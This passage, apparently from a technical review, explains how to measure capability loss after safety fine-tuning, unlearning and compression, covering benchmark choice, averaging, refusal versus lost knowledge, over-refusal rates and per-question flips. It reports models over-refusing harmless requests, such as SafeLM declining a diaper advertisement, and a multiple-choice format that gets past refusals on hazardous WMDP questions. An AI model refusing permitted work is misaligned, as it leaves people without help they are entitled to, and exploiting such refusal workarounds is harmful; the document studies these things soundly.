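| ATU | 44.1 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 82 | 53 | 77 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 32.9 | 64.3 | 58 | 49 | 74 |
| NPO | 27.6 | 52.9 | 63.1 | 58 | 54 | 76 |
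| SimNPO | 27.3 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48 | 51 | 76 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 25.6 | 26.9 | 60.4 | 32 | 31 | 71 |

RMU lowered the model's overall MMLU score by about 2 points and its computer security score by 24. The overall score can't show such a loss because only 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are on computer security. If a model went from 82 correct answers on those questions to 25, the number expected from guessing, its overall score would drop by 0.4 points.

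Separate scores can also change which method looks better. SimNPO and Adaptive-RMU both pushed the cybersecurity score close to chance, and they ended half a point apart on MMLU. But the SimNPO model still answered 48 of the 100 computer-security questions correctly, and the Adaptive-RMU model only 32. (Their virology scores are harder to compare, because Adaptive-RMU also removed far more biology.)

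Losing some adjacent knowledge can be a deliberate choice. For example, some knowledge of computer security helps both attackers and defenders, and a developer may be willing to give up part of it. The developer should make that decision openly and in advance, by listing which related questions the model should still be able to answer. A developer who relies on a single MMLU score can avoid the decision, and a network administrator may then be the one who discovers the loss.

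Adjacent tests also need enough questions. In the paper's main comparison, the adjacent biology scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a sample of about 40 questions. The RMU model scored 15 points below the ATU model on that sample, but only 3.5 points below it on all 310 questions in virology and college biology.

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for side effects inside the model. For each kind of text, they measured how strongly the model's predictions depended on each weight, before and after unlearning. With DPO as the unlearning method, this measure changed by 17.8% on adjacent text and by 7.6% on the text they wanted the model to forget, while accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. A change like this may reflect damage that the questions didn't reveal, or a harmless rearrangement. The internal measure and the accuracy scores gave largely unrelated estimates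 of how well each of the 12 methods confined its effects to the target (a correlation of −0.13). Testers can use the internal measure to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to replace the questions.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Lin and colleagues also studied RLHF, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. In their main version of RLHF, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. They repeated this ten times and tested the model along the way.

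As RLHF training went on, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell only later. A team testing the model partway through would therefore have reported either an improvement or an alignment tax, depending on which of these benchmarks it used.

The choice of test affected which remedy looked best. Lin and colleagues compared mixing pretraining text into RLHF, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, with averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. Mixing in text worked better for reading comprehension, but averaging worked better for translation and common sense. They suggest that the added text was too small a sample of the pretraining data to represent every ability. They also tested averaging separately on Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO. Averaging its weights with those from before DPO raised reading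 scores by 1.46 points, translation by 0.68 and common sense by 0.21.

#### Three measures of the same damage

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) shows an even sharper disagreement. Doshi and Stickland applied the unlearning methods LLMU and RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one experiment they tried to remove all of biology, using Wikipedia articles, and in another they targeted the dangerous knowledge in WMDP. They checked the model's remaining abilities with MMLU, MT-Bench and perplexity on ordinary web text.

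The formula for perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token))

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The original Llama's perplexity of 13.6 means that, on average, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13.6 equally likely tokens. The MMLU scores for the biology experiment leave out the biology subjects.

| Experiment | MMLU before | MMLU after | Perplexity after |
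|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, biology | 64.1 | 60.7 | 2,870 |
| RMU, biology | 64.1 | 54.6 | 38.6 |
| LLMU, WMDP | 65.1 | 51.2 | 25.7 |

In the biology experiment, LLMU scored 6 points higher than RMU on MMLU, but perplexity suggested that LLMU's damage was catastrophic and RMU's fairly mild. Doshi and Stickland found that the two methods did about equally well overall on biology, apart from the MMLU gap on Llama. In the WMDP experiment, LLMU showed the reverse pattern, with MMLU falling by almost 14 points while perplexity less than doubled. Its MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.07 to 5.17, in line with MMLU.

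MMLU and perplexity give different results here because a model can answer an MMLU question correctly just by ranking one letter above three others, while perplexity depends on every token. A few tokens with a probability near zero can raise perplexity enormously, and LLMU could easily produce such tokens because it works by making the unwanted text less probable. Some of the web text probably touched on biology, so part of the rise may be forgetting that the researchers intended. A tester who saw a perplexity of 2,870 should read some of the model's answers before deciding how serious the rise is.

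### When a test cannot register a loss

A benchmark suite can cover the right ability and still miss damage to it, often because the test is too easy. A model that scores 98% can make twice as many mistakes after fine-tuning and still score 96%.

Testers can make a small loss of reliability easier to see by counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right on every one of several tries. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any given question correctly, independently on each try. Its chance of getting a question right five times in a row is 86%. If safety training lowers the single-try chance to 95%, the single-try score falls by only 2 points, but the five-in-a-row score falls from 86% to 77%. In practice the effect is smaller, because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. The method also requires running the test five times, so it is usually simpler to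 use a harder test of the same ability if one exists.

#### Scores near chance

A benchmark can show little capability loss in a model that already scores near chance. The small models that Maini and colleagues pretrained scored about 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so safety training could have erased all their knowledge of the subjects tested and lowered the score by only about 2 points.

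The accuracy expected from guessing also distorts comparisons between tests. A method called SPUL damaged Llama so badly that it scored 24.1% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. Ataee and Triantafillou express each loss as a percentage of the original accuracy, and by that measure SPUL removed 55.1% of Llama's accuracy on WMDP and 59.0% on the adjacent subjects. The adjacent loss looks larger mainly because the original model answered 76% of those questions correctly, against 57% on WMDP, so its accuracy had further to fall before reaching the level of guessing.

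Testers can correct for this by counting only the accuracy above chance:

share lost = (before − after) ÷ (before − chance)

For RMU, the share lost is about 95% on WMDP cybersecurity, 42% on computer security, and 5% on MMLU as a whole. But the formula is unreliable when the first score is close to chance, because a difference of one or two questions can then change the result a lot.

#### Questions the model has already seen

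If some of a benchmark's questions appeared in training, the model may have memorized the answers. Suppose it has memorized the answers to 200 of 500 questions and solves 60% of the others, for a score of 76%. If safety training lowers its success rate on the others to 50% and doesn't affect the memorized answers, the score falls to 70%. The benchmark then shows a loss of 6 points, but the model's success rate on questions it has to solve fell by 10. Safety training might instead disturb the memorized answers and leave the skill intact, in which case the benchmark would show a loss that no user would notice.

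Near copies of the questions can cause a milder version of the problem. Tulu 3, the dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered, includes practice problems modeled on GSM8K, one of their benchmarks. It also includes competition mathematics from the NuminaMath collection, which is good practice for MATH-500. Their filter removed only 7.9% of the NuminaMath examples, whereas one of their baselines, removing a fifth of the dataset at random, would remove about 20%. The filtered model therefore got more practice at competition mathematics than the random baseline did. If it keeps its MATH-500 score, the extra practice may be part of the reason, and the score is weaker evidence about abilities that Tulu 3 doesn't train.

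#### Benchmarks that guided the training

Researchers often save many versions of a model during training and use benchmark scores to choose one. Those scores are then no longer an independent check on the chosen model's capabilities. Doshi and Stickland, for example, needed roughly ten runs for each combination of model, method and dataset as they looked for a version that scored below 20% on the unlearning test, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench.

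The LLMU version trained on WMDP scored 51.2% on MMLU and 5.17 on MT-Bench, only just meeting those conditions. These scores reflect the stopping rule at least as much as the method, and a stricter rule might have produced a more capable model with less unlearning. Perplexity has other faults, but it is the more independent measure here because it was not used in the selection.

Choosing the version with the highest score also makes a model look better than it is. If ten equally capable versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true level, which is as large as many of the losses that safety researchers try to measure. This is another reason to report results on questions that weren't used to choose the version.

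### What an average hides

Many papers average the scores across a benchmark suite. This is convenient, but a gain in one ability can cancel a loss in another. Shen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which compare their method with several standard ones, including RLHF and DPO, show this happening. They report the separate scores, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from them.

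| Test | Parent | After RLHF | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 30.4 | 26.9 | 30.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.0 | 52.3 | 35.1 |
| MATH-500 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| AMC | 36.1 | 36.1 | 33.7 |
| HumanEval | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.4 | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Mean of all six | 42.33 | 42.35 | 40.78 |
| Mean without AlpacaEval | 40.80 | 40.36 | 41.92 |

The mean score barely changed after RLHF, although the model lost 3.5 points on BBH's reasoning tasks. Small gains on other tasks, mostly in conversation, offset that loss.

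DPO lowered the mean by only about 1.6 points, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 50 to 35.1. The parent scores 50 apparently because the judge compares each model's answers with the parent's own, so 35.1 means the judge preferred the DPO model's answers only about a third of the time. Users would probably notice the difference. Without AlpacaEval, DPO would have appeared to raise the model's capability by 1.1 points, and two of the five suites above include no test of instructions or conversation.

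A mean also gives the most weight to whatever the suite tests most often. Half of the SafeChain suite is mathematics and the other half is coding, so its average would hardly fall if a model lost all its knowledge of history and law. Testers can reduce this problem by averaging within each ability first, so that three mathematics tests count as one. They should still publish every score and highlight the largest loss, though in a long list of tests one or two scores will fall by chance.

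### Fixing the suite before training

Developers who choose benchmarks after seeing the results can often find a set that makes the model look good. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, its AlpacaEval score fell from 50.0 to 31.7, and its scores on BBH, MATH-500 and HumanEval fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points. But its AMC score rose from 16.8 to 16.9 and its LiveCodeBench score from 19.0 to 19.8. Researchers who reported only those two tests could have claimed, with accurate figures, that DPO preserved the model's mathematics and coding abilities.

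The main argument for fixing the benchmark suite before training starts is that testers who choose it afterwards can pick the result they like. The prompts, the marking rules and the method of combining scores give them the same opportunity, so the plan should name these as well as the benchmarks. Writing the plan also makes developers consider which capabilities the training is likely to damage while they can still add tests for them.

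The best objection to a fixed public suite is that developers will train toward it, even without meaning to cheat. They can add examples that resemble the tests, or stop training when the scores look good. Some safety methods make this very easy. With Sun and colleagues' projection method, for example, a developer who knows the suite could choose general examples to match it. The benchmark scores would then hold steady while abilities outside the suite declined.

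A reasonable compromise is to choose a core set of public benchmarks in advance and have someone outside the training team hold back a second set that tests the same abilities. The public set lets outsiders compare models and check the questions for errors, which they couldn't do if every test were secret. The developers should see the results on the second set only once, after they have chosen the final model. If they retrain after a poor score and test again, they will gradually tune the model to the second set as well.

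Testers should still be free to add benchmarks after they have settled on a suite. Reddy and colleagues could only discover after running their filter that it had removed so many examples of crashed programs. In a case like that, testers should add a test of error recovery and say in the paper that they added it late.

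## Telling lost ability from refusal to use it

A lower benchmark score after safety fine-tuning doesn't show why the model did worse. The model may have lost the ability to do the task, it may be refusing to do it, or it may be answering in a form that the grader doesn't accept. Developers need to know which, because the remedies differ. Restoring a lost ability takes more training, and reducing unnecessary refusals takes better safety examples, but a formatting problem may only need a better grader.

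### Three figures instead of one

Suppose a parent model answers 80 of 100 biology questions correctly. After safety fine-tuning, it refuses 8 of those 80 and answers the other 92 questions as before. Its score drops to 72, and a developer who sees only the score might conclude that the model has forgotten some biology. The table compares this model with two others that also score 72.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Unreadable | Score | Accuracy on readable answers |
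|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Tuned, has lost knowledge | 72 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 72% | 72% |
| Tuned, refuses | 72 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 72% | 78.3% |
| Tuned, changes its format | 72 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 72% | 78.3% |

Testers can tell these cases apart by reporting the score with refusals counted as wrong, the accuracy on answered questions, and the refusal rate. If the grader can read every answer, the three figures are related as follows:

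score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered questions

For the model that refuses, this is 0.92 × 78.3% = 72%. Testers should count unreadable answers separately and regrade them by hand or with another model.

Accuracy on answered questions can be misleading because it depends on which questions the model refuses. In the example, it fell from 80% to 78.3%, although none of the 92 answers had changed. If the model had instead refused 8 questions that the parent got wrong, its accuracy on answered questions would have risen to 87%, only because the questions it still answered were easier.

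Scoring the parent on the same 92 questions solves this. Its accuracy on them matches the tuned model's in both versions of the example, so the comparison correctly shows no change. This doesn't show whether the tuned model could answer the 8 refused questions. Its loss could be anywhere from nothing, if it can still answer all of them, to 8 points, if it can answer none.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Fable 5, an Anthropic model, with three other commercial models on eight benchmarks. The other three refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share of questions, it ranked last of the four when refusals counted as wrong and first when they were left out. Tests in the style of *Forcing a Letter*, described below, can narrow the range between these two scores.

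On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 got 96.6% of the questions it answered right, while the other three models got between 94.3% and 96.0% of all the questions right. Fable 5 might have benefited from skipping hard questions, but that seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Scoring all four models on only the questions Fable 5 answered would be a more direct check. The comparison shows that refusals can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show how safety training affected Fable 5's abilities, because it doesn't include a parent model.

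### Finding knowledge behind a refusal

Changing the form of a question can reveal whether a model still has knowledge that it refuses to share. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), researchers asked a model WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. The model refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, where its most probable next token was nearly always A, B, C or D. It was also about as accurate on the questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused.

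A multiple-choice version is therefore a simple but partial check on whether the model has kept its knowledge, because recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it. The result also suggests that a benchmark suite made up mostly of multiple-choice tests could show no change after safety fine-tuning, even if the model had begun to refuse many of the same questions when users asked them without answer choices.

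### CapTrack: what a model can do, will do, and how it does it

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark suite built around the difference between ability and behavior. It adapts 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the measurements into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do if prompted well | Knowledge, mathematics and coding; reasoning; use of supplied text; unsupported claims; robustness to rewording, unfamiliar topics and other languages |
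| WILL | What the model does by default | Refusal of harmless, harmful and incomplete requests; how much of a full answer it gives; length, hedging and formatting |
| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Obeying constraints; valid output formats; tool use; keeping to earlier instructions in a conversation; long documents; citations |

The suite handles unreadable answers well. In the CAN tests, if a multiple-choice answer isn't in the expected form, a second model checks whether it matches the correct answer. A separate formatting test under HOW requires the model to answer ordinary exam and mathematics questions in a fixed JSON structure. The suite is less thorough in separating refusals from wrong answers. It checks for needless refusals on GSM8K's mathematics problems, but a refusal on another knowledge test would apparently still count as a wrong answer under CAN.

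Thede and colleagues ran the suite on seven instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on legal or medical material mixed with general examples, using instruction tuning, DPO, or both in turn. The results show which kinds of behavior further training tends to change, but they don't estimate a safety tax because this fine-tuning wasn't safety training. The table gives the percentage change from the original models after instruction tuning on the legal data.

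| Measure | Group | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | Little change | −4.3 | −11.3 |
| Attempts at incomplete requests | WILL | Little change | −17.5 | −54.9 |
| Coverage of the full answer | WILL | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | WILL | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting | WILL | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Instruction following | HOW | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

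Default behavior changed much more than knowledge in the Llama and Gemma models. Thede and colleagues point out that not every change is a loss, since some users prefer short, plain answers. The figure for incomplete requests is especially hard to interpret. The researchers created these requests by cutting the last 100 tokens from long passages that ended with a question, which removed the question. A model that doesn't answer a missing question may be behaving sensibly, but this still counts as a decline.

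The CAN group also showed losses that common benchmarks missed. After the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

When Thede and colleagues compared DPO with instruction tuning using the same amount of data, mix of topics and learning rate, the average decline was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with instruction tuning. Applying DPO to the instruction-tuned Llama models also reduced their loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests the models had kept most of that ability, though DPO may have retaught some of it.

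The researchers also repeated the training with a general dataset, Tulu 3, instead of the legal mixture. Some capabilities declined less than they had with the legal mixture, and others declined more. Further training of almost any kind may therefore make a model terser or less willing to answer, which is another reason to train a matched control.

### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, testers send a model harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many it refuses:

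over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests sent

Two older benchmarks established this approach. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, along with similar prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench, from 2024, is a much larger collection of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with a hard subset of 1,319 prompts.

Leading models now refuse almost nothing on XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered with a refusal. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench is a set of harmful ones.

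| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

Haiku 4.5 refused about three times as many FalseReject prompts as Opus 5, but a tester who used only XSTest would have found hardly any difference between the two models.

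The Opus 5 figures leave out requests that Anthropic's separate safety filter stopped before the model finished answering. The filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so users would have been refused 23.6% of the time. That total is the right figure for measuring what users experience, but a researcher studying what fine-tuning did to the model's weights should exclude the blocked requests, since the filter isn't part of the model.

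Over-refusal varies even more among older models and those from smaller developers. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested open models and found over-refusal rates on OR-Bench from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.7% for Airavata-7B. Airavata refused only 1.6% of the safe prompts on XSTest, so testers should use more than one benchmark. Across the models, over-refusal had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often they complied with harmful requests, so models that refused more harmless requests weren't reliably safer.

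#### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can overcount or undercount them. Across all prompts in Jordan's study, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two other models that judged the replies gave 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. Opus 5 tended to refuse more conversationally, and its rate was 7.0% by phrase matching but 11.5% according to the judge models.

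Model judges are more dependable for measuring over-refusal than for measuring harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers. The over-refusal rates that the two judges gave the models had a correlation of 0.99, while the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36.

Testers also have to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies from 1, a full answer, to 5, a reply that refuses even safe related requests. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative gets a 2. Testers who count a 2 as a refusal will report a higher refusal rate than those who start at 3, so they need to set the threshold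 before comparing the parent with the tuned model.

Models can also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. When Jordan sent the refused harmless prompts four more times, most of the models gave a mixture of answers and refusals to roughly a tenth of them. That share depended heavily on how Jordan treated replies the judges disagreed on. At least for the prompts with mixed replies, a single refusal is poor evidence that the model can't do the task.

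### Did SafeLM lose the ability to follow instructions?

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, report a large drop in a benchmark score that they attribute to over-refusal. Their method adds a label to the pretraining text after every passage of up to about 100 words. The label indicates whether the passage is safe, and the model learns to produce these labels as it writes. They compared a model trained this way with an ordinary baseline and with SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model. All three have 1.7 billion parameters.

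| Model | Average of six knowledge and common-sense tests | IFEval (strict) | Harmless Alpaca requests answered helpfully | Alpaca answers preferred to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.56 | 27.36 | 93.67 | 23.33 |
| SafeLM | 51.73 | 13.12 | 88.66 | 38.00 |
| With safety judgments | 46.77 | 28.10 | 96.00 | 22.33 |

SafeLM had the best knowledge score but less than half the baseline's score on IFEval. Li and colleagues attribute the low IFEval score to severe over-refusal. In their examples, SafeLM refused to write a diaper advertisement and a Shakespearean-style travel itinerary for Japan, calling the style culturally inappropriate for the trip.

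Over-refusal probably explains part of SafeLM's lower IFEval score, but the published figures don't show that it explains all of it. If SafeLM followed instructions as well as the baseline whenever it answered, it would have to refuse about 52% of IFEval's prompts to score 13.12. On the 300 Alpaca requests, a judge found only about 11% of its replies unhelpful. SafeLM may refuse more often on IFEval, since both of the refused examples included formatting rules of the kind IFEval tests. But its instruction tuning also differed from the baseline's, which could have made it worse at following such rules. Its refusal rate on IFEval and its accuracy on the prompts it answered would show how much of the gap comes from refusals.

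SafeLM's high knowledge score doesn't prove that its safety training was harmless, either. It was pretrained on six times as much text as the other two models, which could have hidden any knowledge lost in safety training.

### Should a refusal count as a wrong answer?

There are good arguments for and against counting refusals as wrong answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts both refusals and unreadable answers as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and prevents a model from raising its score by skipping the hard ones. A simpler argument for this scoring is that a student who asks a harmless biology question and gets a refusal has no answer, whether or not the model could have given one.

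If researchers count refusals as wrong answers, they can't tell how much of a drop in the score comes from lost knowledge and how much from refusals. In the example of 100 biology questions, the score would fall by 8 points even if the model had lost no knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because developers can often reduce needless refusals without reteaching the model the subject.

How to score refusals depends on what the developer claims. A developer who says that a model is as useful as before should count refusals of harmless requests as wrong. One who says that safety training did not damage the model's abilities can treat refusals separately, but then needs some evidence about the refused questions, such as the model's answers to multiple-choice versions of them. In either case, the developer should publish the score with refusals counted as wrong, because accuracy on answered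 questions alone could be high even for a model that refuses half of what people ask.

### Losses that developers intend

Some safety training is meant to remove a capability. A developer who uses unlearning to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens wants the model's score on WMDP's biology questions to fall. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, one method lowered that score from about 70% to 33%. If WMDP were one of ten tests in a capability average, this intended drop alone would lower the average by 3.7 points and look like an alignment tax.

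Developers should report intended losses as safety results and leave them out when claiming that a model has kept its capabilities. Before training, they should list the questions these losses will affect and the related questions the model should still answer. Otherwise, they could relabel any unwelcome loss as intentional.

The declaration should specify whether the model is supposed to lose the knowledge or only refuse to share it. The WMDP experiment with multiple-choice questions shows why this distinction matters. A model can refuse to explain something hazardous and still know it, so someone who gets around the refusal may get the information. A high refusal rate is good evidence that the model refuses to share the knowledge, but not that it has lost it.

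Developers can identify intended refusals by labeling each test prompt in advance with the response they want. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biology benchmark labeled this way, BioTIER, in which 144 of the 542 prompts are harmless scientific questions that a model should answer. If all the others call for a refusal, a model that refused everything would behave as intended on 73% of the prompts but answer none of the harmless questions. Developers who claim that a model has kept its capabilities should therefore report its results on those 144 questions separately from the rest.

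## Changes on individual questions behind an unchanged average

If safety fine-tuning makes a model fail some questions it used to get right, and get right an equal number it used to fail, its average score stays the same. Only a paired comparison, which compares the parent model and its safety-tuned version on each question, can reveal these changes.

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Total |
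|---|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Parent wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70% because the 90 losses and 90 gains cancel out. A flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so there are 180 flips and the flip rate is 18%.

change in score = (gains − losses) ÷ questions

flip rate = (gains + losses) ÷ questions

The flip rate is at least as large as the change in score and can be much larger. Two models that both score 70% might agree on every question or disagree on as many as 60%. Testers can't calculate the flip rate from the two scores, so they need to save the result for each question.

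### Evidence from compressed models

Much of the evidence on flips comes from compressed language models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits, and developers tend to cite nearly unchanged benchmark scores as evidence that it did no harm. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression schemes on seven benchmarks. Scores stayed within about 2 points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one scheme, a mild 8-bit method, caused almost no flips.

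The gains roughly matched the losses, which is surprising because three of the four options on each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the models' lower confidence in their wrong answers. On MMLU questions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got right, the probability of its preferred option was on average 0.76 higher than that of the runner-up. On questions it got wrong, the average lead was only 0.43, so a small disturbance could more easily change the answer. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became right.

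*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 paired evaluations from public records, each comparing an original model with a compressed version on one test. The models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. In 145 evaluations, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models still differed on individual questions.

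The median flip rate among the 145 ties was 7.2%. In the most extreme tie, on a 198-question test, a compressed model missed 34 questions that the original model had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. Singh warns against treating that case as typical, because exact ties are more likely to happen by chance on short tests.

All of this evidence is about compression. The two-by-two table also works for fine-tuning, because it can compare any two models that answer the same questions, but the rates of losses and gains may differ. Developers who compress a model want to preserve its behavior, and compression changes its answers in no particular direction, whereas safety fine-tuning changes its behavior on purpose. If fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse chemistry questions, for example, it will cause many losses and few gains, and the score will fall.

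Moving to a new version of a model is somewhat closer to fine-tuning. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using repeated answers to separate reliable changes from luck. Performance changed reliably on 21% of questions after a minor Llama update and on 28% after a move to a new Qwen generation. Average accuracy rose in both cases, but the reliable changes included both gains and losses. New versions can differ in much more than their safety training, so we can't infer from these figures what rate to expect from safety fine-tuning alone.

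### Forgetting and gains after further training

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) applied the two-by-two table to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some form of further training. They call the share of questions lost "forgetting" and the share gained "backward transfer". Both are 9% in the example of 1,000 questions.

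Counting question by question matters because pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable. A model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same score, but it gives a wrong answer to anyone who asks about the forgotten one. Counting this way also revealed more forgetting than comparing averages did. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given extra training on code, the averages suggested little forgetting in some subjects where the question-by-question results showed a moderate amount.

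#### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some apparent forgetting on multiple-choice tests is only a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many losses guessing would cause and subtract them:

losses expected from guessing = (1 − before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − after)

Here "before" and "after" are the two accuracies and k is the number of options. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times for every correct guess, so dividing the parent's error rate by three gives its share of correct guesses. Multiplying this share by the tuned model's error rate estimates how many of those correct guesses turned into errors.

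In the paper's worked example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. If there are no gains, raw forgetting is 10%. The parent's share of lucky answers is 20% ÷ 3, or about 6.7%, and 30% of that is 2%. Corrected forgetting is therefore 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give it as "about 6%", which doesn't match their own formula.)

The formula for gains gives the same number, so the correction removes as many gains as losses. In the example of 1,000 questions, it would remove 30 of each, leaving 60 losses and 60 gains.

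That correction may be too small, because the formula assumes that the parent's guesses are unrelated to which questions the tuned model fails. Suppose both models know the same 600 answers and guess at random on the other 400 questions. Each will guess about 100 correctly and score 70%, but only about 25 of those questions will be the same for both models. The comparison will show about 75 losses and 75 gains even though no knowledge has changed, and the correction will remove only 30 of each.

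Harmon and colleagues used a second check that doesn't depend on this assumption. They ran every test at least three times and looked at questions on which pairs of runs agreed. The overall patterns were the same.

#### Results by type of training

The table summarizes their findings. "Low" means under 10% of questions, "moderate" 10 to 20%, and "high" more than 20%.

| Further training | Forgetting | Gains |
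|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, worst for culture and knowledge | Moderate, largest in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high, largest in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics |
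| Reasoning training of an instruct model, much data | Varies by model | Varies by model |

In the 2025 version of the study, Harmon and colleagues put only two tests in the culture group, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the results for culture rest on little evidence. Reasoning models trained on a narrow range of material, such as code alone, generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture, which is a more useful finding for developers.

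None of these categories is safety fine-tuning, so their results may not predict its effects. The small-dataset row includes s1.1-32B, which forgot little while learning to reason. In the Safety Tax experiment, the same model lost almost 31 points of average accuracy after training on only 1,000 DirectRefusal examples.

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that "forgetting" is also too strong a word for what they measured. Some of the code-trained models answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the letter beside it, or put the answer inside a program, so the knowledge may still have been there. Many of the gains probably have a similar explanation, since instruction tuning makes it easier for a model to use knowledge it already has.

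### Measuring the parent against itself

Many flips have nothing to do with training. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this "prediction noise". The amount differs greatly between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran models twice on the same questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 on 294 questions, or 10.9%. These rates are rough because they come from only two runs.

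Noise could account for every flip in the example of 1,000 questions. A model that always gets 520 of them right, always gets 120 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 360 will score about 70% on each run. From one run to the next, about 180 of its answers will switch between right and wrong, a flip rate of 18% without any training.

Testers can reduce this noise by making the model always choose its most probable next token. But if two options are almost equally probable, even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model chooses.

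Differences in grading can cause flips too. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same output raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%, which means at least a third of the questions flipped. Testers should therefore use the same grading rule for both models and check that it extracts each model's answers correctly.

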